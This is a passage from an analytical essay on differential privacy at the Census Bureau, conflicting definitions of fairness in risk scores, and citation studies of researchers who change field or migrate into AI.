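Dwork and other leading researchers replied in *An American privacy emergency* (2026) that the order will bring less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. A simplified version of one of their examples shows why coarsening can fail. A town has one brewery and one bottling company, so the bureau publishes only their combined staff of 30. If the brewery is a public company that reports 18 employees, anyone can work out that the bottler has 12. The researchers also think the motive was political, because a group that campaigned against differential privacy had complained that it would prevent anyone from finding out individuals' citizenship status.

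The early effects are in dispute. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users blames the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials conceded they will be unable to publish some data, while Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26* reports their assurance that no product will end. Both can be true, because a product can continue with fewer and coarser tables.

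Swapping also made the data less accurate, but the bureau kept the details secret, so users could not calculate by how much. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* says the 2020 system let the bureau report the system's effect on data quality more openly than in earlier censuses. This openness probably made the method easier to criticize. The theorists had also known since 2006 that statisticians strongly preferred published tables to a system that answers questions one at a time. The mathematics works best for that kind of system, but a census has to publish tables.

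### Definitions of fairness that conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among people who did not reoffend, the score labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score was fair because a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

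Later that year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that such demands generally conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, a score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the score must wrongly flag a larger share of the people who won't reoffend in the group with the higher rate.

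| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Nobody has treated the groups differently on purpose, yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get the label. In general, let *p* be the share of a group who will reoffend, *t* the share of them whom the score flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then

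*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* is different, *f* must also differ, unless the score flags nobody who won't reoffend or catches nobody who will. Better data or a better algorithm can reduce the errors, but the conflict remains as long as there are any. ProPublica and the company had each measured something real, and the proofs showed that they were disagreeing about which kind of equality matters.

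Dwork had begun working on fairness a few years earlier, using a different definition under which an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), she gives the example of a minority whose best students go into mathematics and a majority whose best students go into finance. A program that looks for talent by picking finance students is unfair to the minority and misses good people. Correcting this unfairness requires a measure of how similar any two applicants are. Dwork called this a much harder problem than privacy: "I don't think humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom."

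### What made definition possible

Encryption was unusually well suited to this approach. Everyone agreed who the adversary was and what counted as a win, and anybody could check a claimed win by playing the two-message game. The definition also had a natural baseline in what the adversary could guess without the encrypted message. Complexity theorists were already studying problems that seemed hard enough to build encryption on. The blog post *A perspective on AI safety* proposes borrowing cryptography's explicit threat models and assumptions for AI systems.

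Data privacy also has an adversary, but that adversary may be a legitimate user, so Dwork and her colleagues had to change the baseline to a world in which one person's data are different. They could prove how much privacy a given *ε* provides, but not how much accuracy a country should give up for it. Politicians made that decision in 2026.

Fairness involves competing reasonable aims rather than an adversary whom everyone wants to defeat. A defendant wants not to be wrongly flagged, while a judge wants a label to mean the same thing for everyone, and an exact definition has to favour one of these aims. Dwork advised making the measure of similarity between people public and letting people argue about it.

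## What millions of papers show about researchers who change field

Publication databases include forgotten papers as well as famous ones, so they give fairer evidence than the histories do about what happens when researchers take up unfamiliar subjects. Two large studies of these databases measured different things, and their results seem to conflict. One found that papers far from their authors' earlier work were less likely than others to be widely cited, while the other found that papers whose authors came from a distant field were more likely to be. Neither study followed researchers who had changed field permanently.

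### How to measure a pivot

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Nature, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They gave each paper a *pivot size* from 0 to 1, which measures how far its references depart from those in its author's earlier work. To calculate it, they compared how often the paper cites each journal with how often all the author's papers from the previous three years cited it.

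Think of each list as an arrow with one coordinate per journal. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, and 0 if the lists have no journal in common. If *p* is the list of past references and *q* the list for the new paper, then

pivot size = 1 − (*p* · *q*) / (|*p*| × |*q*|).

Suppose a mathematician's recent papers cite journal A 40 times and journal B 30 times. The new paper cites B six times and C, a machine-learning journal, eight times. The arrows have lengths √(40² + 30²) = 50 and √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the pivot size is

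1 − (40 × 0 + 30 × 6 + 0 × 8) / (50 × 10) = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

A new paper that cited A and B in the old proportions would score 0, and one that cited only C would score 1. When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average their pivot sizes.

Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. An author who had already studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18, one who had worked on immunity to HIV and influenza scored 0.51, and one who had mostly modelled crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

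Researchers who stay in their field have an average pivot size of about 0.5. When researchers enter a new field, out of 22 broad ones, the average rises only to about 0.7. Pivot size therefore includes many changes of subject within a field, as well as brief collaborations outside it, such as when a statistician helps some doctors with one paper and then returns to statistics.

### The pivot penalty

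Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5% most cited of its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. If pivoting made no difference, the rate would be 5% at every pivot size. This *pivot penalty* also appears in average citations. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the mean for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it has grown since 1970. It also appears in US patents.

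Papers that make a large pivot are less likely to be highly cited than papers that make a small one. This contradicts an argument often made for risky moves, that most will fail but the few successes will be spectacular. Hill and colleagues compared the 10% of papers with the smallest pivots to the 10% with the largest. The small-pivot papers were about three times as likely to reach the top 10% of citations. When the threshold was raised to the top 1% and the top 0.1%, the gap widened to as much as sevenfold.

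A hit rate of 2.2% still produces many hits. Hill and colleagues sorted the papers by pivot size into twenty equal groups. The group with the largest pivots has about 1.3 million papers, and about 28,000 of those were hits. A writer looking for brilliant outsiders would therefore find many real examples, even though there is a penalty for large pivots.

These figures cover only work that found a publisher. To see what happens before that, Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, papers that their authors had posted online before publication, from 2015 to 2018. Journals eventually published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots but only about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same share held for the main sample, the hit rate of the largest pivots would fall from 2.2% to about 1.5% of attempts. (The supplement to the paper calls this a reduction of two-thirds,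 which seems to be a slip for one-third.)

The mix of journals a paper cites explains very little of the penalty for large pivots. Earlier research had suggested that it could matter, because highly cited papers tend to cite mostly journals that other papers also cite together, and to add a few unusual pairings. Large pivots usually have the unusual pairings but lack the conventional base. Yet among papers from 2010 with middling conventionality, the chance of a hit falls by 10.1 percentage points from the smallest pivots to the largest, and allowing for both novelty and conventionality only reduces this to 9.8 points.

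### The same author, pivoting and not pivoting

Weaker researchers may pivot more often, so Hill and colleagues compared each author's papers with one another. They used papers from 2005 to 2010 by people who had published more than once in the same journal, so the papers they compared had also passed the same editors and reached much the same readers.

| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a hit (top 5%) as pivot size goes from 0 to 1 |
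|---|---|
| All papers | 7.5 points |
| Papers by the same author | 4.1 points |
| Papers by the same author in the same journal | 3.1 points |

Almost half of the penalty for pivoting disappears when papers by the same author are compared. In another sample, from 2010, about a third disappears. So part of the penalty comes from differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't, and part of the rest comes from where pivoting authors manage to publish. But even among an author's papers in the same journal, those that pivot further do worse.

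The smaller figures are more relevant to somebody deciding whether to move. From the comparison across all papers, Hill and colleagues estimate that switching to a new broad field lowers the chance of a hit by about 2 percentage points, or 40%. Based on the slopes for the same author, the usual increase in pivot size of 0.2 would lower it by about one percentage point.

Researchers also choose when to pivot, and some may do it because their old line of work has stopped producing results. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed people into new subjects, starting with 13,455 retracted papers. Researchers who had relied on a retracted paper, but had not written it, might have to find something else to work on. Hill and colleagues compared them with researchers who had published at a similar rate and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

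After the retraction, those who had cited the paper more than once increased their pivot size by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points. If pivoting caused the whole fall, a pivot from 0 to 1 would cost

0.7 / 0.037 ≈ 19 points.

That is three to four times the penalty of about 5 points for the same author in the 2010 sample. The retraction probably hurt these people in other ways, since they may have lost credibility or months of work that depended on the bad result. Researchers forced out of a subject may also be less prepared for the next one than those who leave because they have had an idea. The experiment does show that researchers make larger pivots and have fewer hits when a result they relied on is retracted, but it is a poor guide to the penalty for a voluntary move.

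A smaller version of the test used a large 2015 project that tried to repeat 100 psychology studies and failed with 64 of them. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies pivoted slightly more afterwards, by 0.014, and their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. By the same arithmetic, a full pivot would lower the hit rate by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is also very imprecise, so part of the excess may be chance.

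The pandemic, by contrast, pulled people towards a subject. Papers from 2020 were too recent to have gathered many citations, so Hill and colleagues rated them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. Among the roughly 95,500 papers on COVID-19, the penalty still appeared, but in only 59.5% of the 111 fields with enough of these papers, compared with 89.5% of fields for other work from that year. Part of the reason may be that smaller numbers of papers make the field-by-field results noisier. The penalty may also weaken when a subject is so new that it has few insiders, as with X-ray astronomy in the 1960s.

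COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was typical for their fields, and more authors who had never worked together. Large teams and new collaborators generally went with higher impact, but larger pivots still did worse in both large and small teams, with or without new collaborators. Papers that acknowledged a grant also showed this penalty, though grants mostly supported small pivots.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous expert praised the data in an earlier version of the study but raised several concerns. Rewards for pivoting might come late, journals' preferences might have changed, and Hill and colleagues had compared journals when they could have compared fields. The published supplement answers some of these concerns. The penalty is similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years,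 and it remains when references are sorted into 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals. The reviewer also thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and this criticism still stands.

The choice of journals as the measure can matter, especially in computing. The three largest of the ten fields with no penalty are branches of computing. Hill and colleagues note that databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who publishes at the same conference every year seems to keep changing subject. The larger branches of computing do have the usual penalty, but alignment researchers also publish much of their work at conferences or only online, so pivot size would describe their careers badly.

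### Expeditions to distant journals

The more encouraging evidence comes from *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023). Shi and Evans used 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents, and studied the impact of those that appeared up to 2000. They looked at where authors publish, while Hill and colleagues looked at what authors cite.

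Their model gives each journal a list of probabilities of belonging to each of several fields. Nobody names the fields in advance. The model works them out from which journals papers cite together. If *θ<sub>v</sub>* is the list for the journal in which a paper appears, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* the list for a journal in which its authors have published, then

*expedition novelty* = the average of 1 − *θ<sub>i</sub>* · *θ<sub>v</sub>* over all the journals in the authors' records.

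With only two fields, a physics journal might have the list (0.9, 0.1) and a biology journal (0.1, 0.9). For a physicist who has published only in the physics journal and now publishes in the biology journal, the expedition novelty is

1 − (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.82.

Another paper in the physics journal would score 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.

Shi and Evans count a paper as a hit if it is among the 10% most cited of its year. In biomedicine, the papers with the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, so about 35% of them were. The link was even stronger in physics.

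Two other measures were more weakly linked to impact. One is higher when a single author has published in an unusual range of fields, and the other when a team's members come from an unusual set of fields. Hits increased gradually as either measure rose. Expeditions were associated with more hits even when the authors had conventional careers and similar backgrounds. Shi and Evans describe scientists who go to another field and work on a problem its members already recognise, but approach it in a way those members don't expect. Robert May's early papers on insects and their parasites fit that description rather well.

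Shi and Evans found no significant link between expeditions and hits in patents. Patent examiners don't enforce the boundaries between disciplines as journal reviewers do, and Shi and Evans think distant moves are so common among inventors that they no longer signal anything.

The journal published the reviewers' reports, which carry the paper's earlier title, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprises Produced by Expeditions of Outsiders*. One reviewer objected that there are probably many surprising combinations, "but many of them are crackpot ideas", and that the study could include only those that had survived peer review. Shi and Evans agreed and added this limitation to the paper. They also don't claim that expeditions cause the extra citations.

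### Why both results can hold

A paper can be a large pivot without being an expedition, and vice versa. The table gives examples for a researcher trained as a physicist.

| The physicist's paper | Pivot size | Expedition novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Cites biology, appears in a physics journal | Large | Small |
| Cites the usual physics, appears in a biology journal | Small | Large |
| Cites biology, appears in a biology journal, soon after the move | Large | Large |
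| Cites biology, appears in a biology journal, five years after the move | Small | Medium |

In the second row, the physicist uses familiar tools in a paper for readers in a new field. If the paper is a hit, it raises the hit rate for both expeditions and small pivots. In the first row, the physicist reads up on biology but writes for physicists, which may impress neither group. Both studies are right if hits are common in the second row and rare in the first.

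The two studies could really conflict only on the third row, and neither headline figure isolates it. The differences in method matter here. Hill and colleagues compare a paper with others from its own field and year, while Shi and Evans compare it with everything in the same database from that year. Some biomedical specialties are cited more than others, so if expeditions tend to lead into those specialties, or into widely read journals, they will produce many hits for that reason alone. The difference in periods also matters, because Shi and Evans stop in 2000 and the pivot penalty has been growing.

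Selection by editors and reviewers could account for more of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders and insiders each submit 1,000 papers to the same journal, and that 40 of the outsiders' papers and 80 of the insiders' would be hits if published. The editors distrust outsiders and accept only 100 of their papers, including 35 of the good ones. They accept 800 from insiders, including all 80 good ones. Among published papers, 35% of the outsiders' are hits and only 10% of the insiders', so outsiders seem to do 3.5 times as well. But insiders got 80 hits from their 1,000 submissions and outsiders got 35, so an insider who submitted a paper was more than twice as likely to produce a hit.

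The real filter may be milder than this. Journals eventually published about two-thirds of the preprints with the largest pivots. Even if the other third were all worthless, removing them would raise the hit rate of the rest by only half. But those preprints counted as published whichever journal took them, and people who post a preprint have already finished a paper. A journal in a distant field may be much harder to get into, and many outsiders presumably give up before they have anything to submit. So selection could explain some or most of the 3.5-fold difference, and we can't tell which from published papers alone.

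The last row matters most for researchers who change field. Hill and colleagues look back only three years, so a physicist who has worked in biology for five years has small pivots again. Shi and Evans look at every journal a paper's authors have ever published in. In the two-field example, someone who has published in one physics journal and one biology journal has an expedition novelty of (0.82 + 0.18)/2 = 0.50 for a new biology paper, while a lifelong biologist has 0.18. By 1976, when May published his review of chaotic populations, he had been writing about ecology for several years. The journals he cited were probably no longer changing much, but his publication record still included many physics papers.

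The pivot penalty is hard to apply to researchers who move to a new field and stay there. If a theorist changes field, writes mediocre papers for three years while learning the subject, and then has twenty excellent years, the mediocre papers count as large pivots and the excellent ones as small pivots. This successful move would therefore make the measured penalty worse. Hill and colleagues studied the outcomes of single papers and left longer shifts of direction to future research. Their results are good evidence that the first papers after a move will disappoint, on average, but offer little evidence about work done ten years later.

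### Moving early and moving late

It isn't clear from the data of Hill and colleagues that it matters much that senior researchers have more expertise to transfer than beginners, or that they have more to lose. Across all authors, the penalty for a pivot from 0 to 1 starts at 6.4 points and grows by about a tenth of a point for each year since the author's first publication, reaching 8.5 points after twenty years.

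Comparing each author's papers with one another gives the opposite order. Among researchers who had each published five papers in the previous three years, the penalty was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points from the tenth year on. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so the differences could be due to chance. Established researchers shouldn't expect to avoid the penalty, but they have no clear reason to expect a larger one than early-career researchers face.

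Changing topic is a milder step than changing field, and its link to productivity seems to depend on career stage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng et al., 2019) compared the most productive 10% of scientists with the rest. The productive scientists switched topics less often than the others in roughly the first twelve years of their careers, and more often after that. The pattern was the same without the productive scientists whose papers drew few citations.

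Zeng and colleagues suggest that some young scientists switch because their first topic was dull or too hard, in which case low output causes the switching. Later on, success may make switching easier, since a professor with a large group and steady grants can start on a new topic while students carry on with the old one. The findings therefore don't establish that people should specialise first and explore later.

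People at the very start of a career have no reputation to lose by changing field, and little expertise to waste. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The study measured how far apart the two subjects were by comparing word counts in their research abstracts, about ten million in all.

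They then compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, allowing for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's university, research experience and demographic factors. An applicant who made a pivot of average size was 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in, a relative drop of about 5.3% given the overall acceptance rate of 15%. This penalty is small, equivalent to lowering an undergraduate average by 0.06 points on a four-point scale, which a single mediocre exam could do.

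Recommendation letters may help. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for researchers who had a recommender publishing in the target field, though on the study's main measure of distance this difference could be due to chance. Scholars who move later can also have such sponsors, as May had in Charles Birch.

Among students who enrolled, pivoters graduated more slowly on average. At any given time, a pivoter who was still enrolled was 10.7% less likely to graduate. If 20 of every 100 ordinary students still enrolled graduate in a given year, about 18 of every 100 comparable pivoters will. Xiang and colleagues found no reliable difference in how many papers the students published or how often they were cited. Pivoters were also no more likely than other students to be in the top 20% of their cohort, so there was no sign that pivoting was a risk that occasionally led to exceptional results.

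This equality could make pivoting look less harmful than it is, because pivoters faced a harder test at admission and those who got in may have been unusually good in ways that no record shows. Xiang and colleagues also matched students to publications only roughly, and counted the 28% they couldn't find in the database as having published nothing. The study still helps explain why researchers do worse after a pivot. Established scientists may do worse because they leave behind their reputation and contacts. Students have hardly any of either to lose, yet pivoting slows them down too. The most likely reason is that they know less about the new subject, although students who change subject may also differ from others in persistence or interests.

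### What citations leave out

A citation records only that somebody mentioned a paper, so citation counts give Crick and colleagues' comma-free code credit for the years when it misled people, and would give Rashevsky credit for citing himself. Citation counts also favour papers about tools. One of Shi and Evans's examples is a 1997 paper on a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA. It drew on a very unusual combination of fields, though its biology was not surprising. It became one of the fifteen most cited papers of all time because so many biologists used the program.

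Prize committees judge papers differently from the researchers who cite them. Shi and Evans scored papers separately for unusual combinations of subject matter and of cited journals. The journal score predicted citations better. But Nobel-winning papers in medicine, while nearly always highly cited, combined unusual subject matter with a more conventional set of journals than average. Shi and Evans explain this by arguing that disciplines award prizes and that each discipline undervalues work from other disciplines. The data fit equally well with the view that citation counts overstate the value of such work.

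Researchers may also pivot for reasons that citations don't measure. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues before relations between the two countries worsened. Those who pivoted had less citation impact, consistent with the penalty. But those who stayed close to their old topics lost more funding, so pivoting may have kept some laboratories open.

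Citation habits, though, are unlikely to explain the whole penalty. Hill and colleagues found that inventors are less likely to cite a paper in their patents if it was a large pivot for its researchers. For patents from listed companies, they also used an estimate of market value based on how the share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Patents that took inventors further from their earlier work were worth substantially less, even though investors have no reason to care whether an inventor belongs to the right scholarly circle.

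The strongest evidence in favour of outsiders comes from contest results rather than citations. In the InnoCentive contests that Jeppesen and Lakhani studied, solvers were more likely to win when their own field was further from the problem's. But the solvers were anonymous and the firms had set written criteria. A researcher who changes field has neither advantage, because reviewers usually know the author's name and they decide for themselves what makes a paper good.

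Anonymity and clear criteria may not fully explain why outsiders had an advantage in the contests but face a penalty in ordinary research. A contest solver needed only one good idea and could skip every problem that didn't suggest one, whereas someone who moves to a new field has to keep finding ideas. Researchers who make a large pivot also typically compete with specialists on questions the specialists are good at, while specialists had already failed to solve most of the contest problems.

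Nature's editors argued in an editorial that science should encourage and reward exploring new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. That would be right if the penalty exists mostly because readers ignore good work by outsiders. If it exists mostly because a new subject takes a long time to learn, rewarding more pivots would produce more weak papers, and funding a year or two of study before the first paper might do more good. These studies can't show how much of the penalty each explanation accounts for.

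Citations are least reliable as a measure of how newcomers help other people's research. Neither Delbrück's phage treaty nor his summer course would have added a highly cited paper to his record.

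## What happens to a field when outsiders arrive

The pivot penalty concerns researchers who change subject. For people who fund or lead a field, it matters more whether the field does better work once newcomers arrive. Outsiders prefer fields that already look promising, so comparing popular fields with unpopular ones can't show whether the newcomers helped. Economists have therefore studied events that changed who worked in a field for reasons unrelated to research, such as early deaths, Nazi racial laws and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

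### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea on the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 12,935 elite researchers by their grants, citations, patents and honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

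Each of these stars had worked in one or more narrow subfields. To define a subfield, Azoulay and colleagues started from a recent paper by the star's laboratory and searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for related papers. PubMed's algorithm compares words and subject keywords, not citations or collaborations. For example, it found 72 papers related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, which averaged 76 papers each when the star died.

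For comparison, they looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by stars of similar age who were still alive. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields had grown at similar rates, although the matching had not used growth rates.

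They needed a comparison because work in a subfield usually grows and then fades, whether or not a star dies. Suppose yearly output falls from 100 papers to 90 in the comparison subfields, and from 100 to 98 in those that lost a star. The estimated effect of the death is then a rise of about 9% (98/90 ≈ 1.09), even though the number of papers fell.

By this measure, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. (Neither figure includes the star's own papers.) Both effects grew over the following years. The average subfield had about 3.3 papers a year by people who had never worked with the star, so the rise amounts to roughly one extra paper every three or four years. But the extra papers were unusually successful:

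| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Between the top 25% and the top 5% | +13% |
| Between the top 5% and the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows could be due to chance.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though few were beginners. They worked on its central topics but took their ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield became about 14% more common, while the number that cited some of its work barely changed. The newcomers also drew on more recent research. Their papers did not overturn the subfield's existing views.

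### What had kept the outsiders away

Few of the stars were in a position to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more heavily cited half of the stars, and by 4% after the deaths of the other half.

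Outsiders also seem to have avoided close-knit subfields. In the subfields of the more cited stars, the rise was 22% where papers had been relatively unlike one another and 7% where they had been alike. It was also smaller where researchers mostly published with one another, and where the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but nearly all are in the same direction.

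That the stars deterred outsiders is an inference, since nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. They may also have seen no point in competing with a famous laboratory that was answering the best questions so quickly. The results fit Planck's remark loosely at best, because he was thinking of an older generation that would not change its mind, and the deaths of the oldest stars had little effect.

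It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The entrants did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. "Outsider" here means somebody new to a cluster of about 76 papers, usually a researcher from another part of biomedicine, which is a much shorter move than from physics to biology.

### Chemists expelled from Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university teachers. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger traced all 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them found work in the United States. These 26 were 45 years old on average in 1933, compared with 49 for the other dismissed professors.

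Moser and colleagues studied 166 technical fields in which German or Austrian chemists had taken out US patents. Émigrés had at least one patent in 60 of them. They then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own.

| Average US patents per field and year | Before 1933 | From 1933 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | 138.0 |
| Fields with patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | 30.2 |

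The difference between the two increases is about 108 patents per year. Allowing for the age of each field and other influences reduces it to 75, or 31% of the average for the comparison fields.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody could have been planning a career in America. This method gives an increase of 71%. The higher figure suggests that émigrés ended up in less promising fields than they would have chosen, which fits accounts of antisemitism in American industry. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, reportedly because he looked too Jewish. Both estimates shrink or become less precise if the analysis allows each field its own earlier trend.

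American inventors already working in the émigrés' fields did not benefit. The study followed 210,410 people with patents from before 1933, and those with more of their work in émigré fields became slightly less likely to patent again. The growth came from people new to those fields. About 58 extra inventors entered each émigré field every year, including 44 who had never patented in any of the 166 fields.

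Some of these inventors had learned directly from the émigrés. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Many would have become inventors anyway, but 83% of their later patents were only in émigré fields. The effect on American patenting was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, about twenty years after the dismissals.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

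For most of the period from 1922 to 1992, the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated when the Soviet Union collapsed. About 30% settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of the main study of the emigration.

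*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet specialities to those whose research did not. Almost nobody had foreseen the collapse, so the mathematicians had not chosen their subjects expecting to compete. The Americans with the most overlap published less afterwards. They became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a "home run" paper.

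The émigrés' own students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, so total output hardly changed. Borjas and Doran attribute this to the limited number of university posts and the limited attention mathematicians could give to new work.

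In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that some American mathematicians also moved away from the fields that had received many émigrés. If the newcomers had mainly made those fields more fertile, the Americans should have moved towards them.

Mathematicians at the time were enthusiastic about the visitors. "It's been fantastic," Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the New York Times in 1990. Both accounts can be right, because a mathematician can learn a lot from new colleagues and still lose a job to one of them. Counts of papers and citations also don't measure whether the theorems became deeper.

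### Changing country without changing subject

The chemists and mathematicians in these two studies moved between countries and mostly kept their disciplines. They were already experts when they arrived, whereas Delbrück spent years learning a new subject when he took up phages. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well a theorist will do in an unfamiliar field.

The effects on established researchers are more likely to carry over. Neither study found that they became more productive, even though the newcomers knew things they did not. The benefits went to students and new recruits, and in chemistry they took a decade or more to appear. Judging newcomers by what they do for established researchers in the first few years would probably miss these benefits.

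Whether newcomers displace others seems to depend on whether the field can grow. One inventor's patent does not take another inventor's place, and American chemical companies could hire more chemists, but mathematics departments could not add posts at will. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also measured different things and there were far fewer émigré chemists than mathematicians. If it is right, bringing senior mathematicians into AI alignment would harm younger researchers less when new funding paid for the mathematicians' posts.

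### The rush into AI

Many researchers have moved into AI from other areas of computer science. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million papers published between 1990 and 2025. It labelled authors each year as working in AI, systems (such as networks, databases and security) or theory, based on the area of most of their papers. Authors changed label 918,862 times, and 53.8% of the changes were into AI.

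Because that percentage is above half, moves into AI must have outnumbered moves out. There were about 494,000 moves in and no more than 424,000 out, for a net gain of at least 70,000. But a researcher's label can change without a lasting move to a new field. A security researcher who writes mostly about machine learning for one year and then goes back to security is counted as moving twice.

Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career and report that the probability of moving into AI peaks at "age 31.8". However, their supplement defines age as years since a researcher's first publication. Someone who first published at 25 would reach the peak at about 57, late in most careers.

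The estimate compares people who have spent equally long in their current subfield, so it does not mean that most migrants are close to retirement. In the same analysis, each further active year in one subfield lowers the odds of leaving for AI by about 18%, which outweighs the effect of a longer career. People who stay in one subfield therefore become less likely to move each year. The probability of moving also peaks among researchers at the 82nd percentile for earlier publications, so those who move tend to be well established but not the most prolific.

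The range of topics narrowed over the same period. Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient to measure how unequally they were used. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a single keyword accounts for nearly all uses. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Within eight years, the coefficient had reached 0.33. If there were only two keywords, this rise would mean the more common one went from 76% of uses to 83%.

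### Did the migrants cause the narrowing?

The dates suggest that migration alone did not narrow AI's topics. In every year studied, AI gained more researchers from the other subfields than it lost to them, but its topics did not begin to narrow until 2017. The Transformer probably drove both trends by giving people inside and outside AI a reason to work on the same thing. Lu and colleagues show that the trends occurred together, but do not test whether one caused the other.

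Migration could still have made the narrowing worse. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, and a shift that large can concentrate keywords across computer science even if AI remains as varied as before. Separating the two effects would require comparing the topics of recent arrivals with those of people already in AI.

At first, the arrival of so many people coincided with more new ideas. Lu and colleagues also counted nouns that had never before appeared regularly in abstracts, as a measure of new ideas. The share of new nouns jumped after the Transformer, as it had after an image-recognition breakthrough in 2012, and then declined. AI gained more new nouns than the rest of computer science, where the rate fell below its pre-2012 level. The measure is crude because it counts a new product's name as much as a new concept. Structural biology,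 the study of the shapes of large molecules, had a similar rise and fall after a breakthrough in microscopy, so the pattern may not be limited to AI or to fields with heavy corporate funding.

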